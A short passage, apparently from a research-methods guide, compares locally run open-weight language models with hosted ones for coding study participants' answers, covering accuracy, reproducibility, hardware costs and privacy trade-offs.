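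Larger local models can do as well as some hosted ones. At Stanford, two open-weight OpenAI models run locally, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, were among seven models that matched the specialists' average accuracy of 96.2%. They did not differ significantly from the best hosted models tested, but the hosted models dated from early 2025 or before, so this result may not hold for the strongest hosted models now.

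Running a model locally also makes the sixth step easier. The Stanford researchers could name the exact files they used for the two local models, which another team can download and run. But a team that runs a model locally has to buy or rent the hardware and keep it secure.

A research team could reasonably try a local model on the development records first. If it looks likely to meet the acceptance limits, the team can avoid sending participants' answers to an outside company. If not, the team can use the same records to measure how much accuracy a hosted model would add, and the ethics committee can weigh that gain against the risk to privacy.
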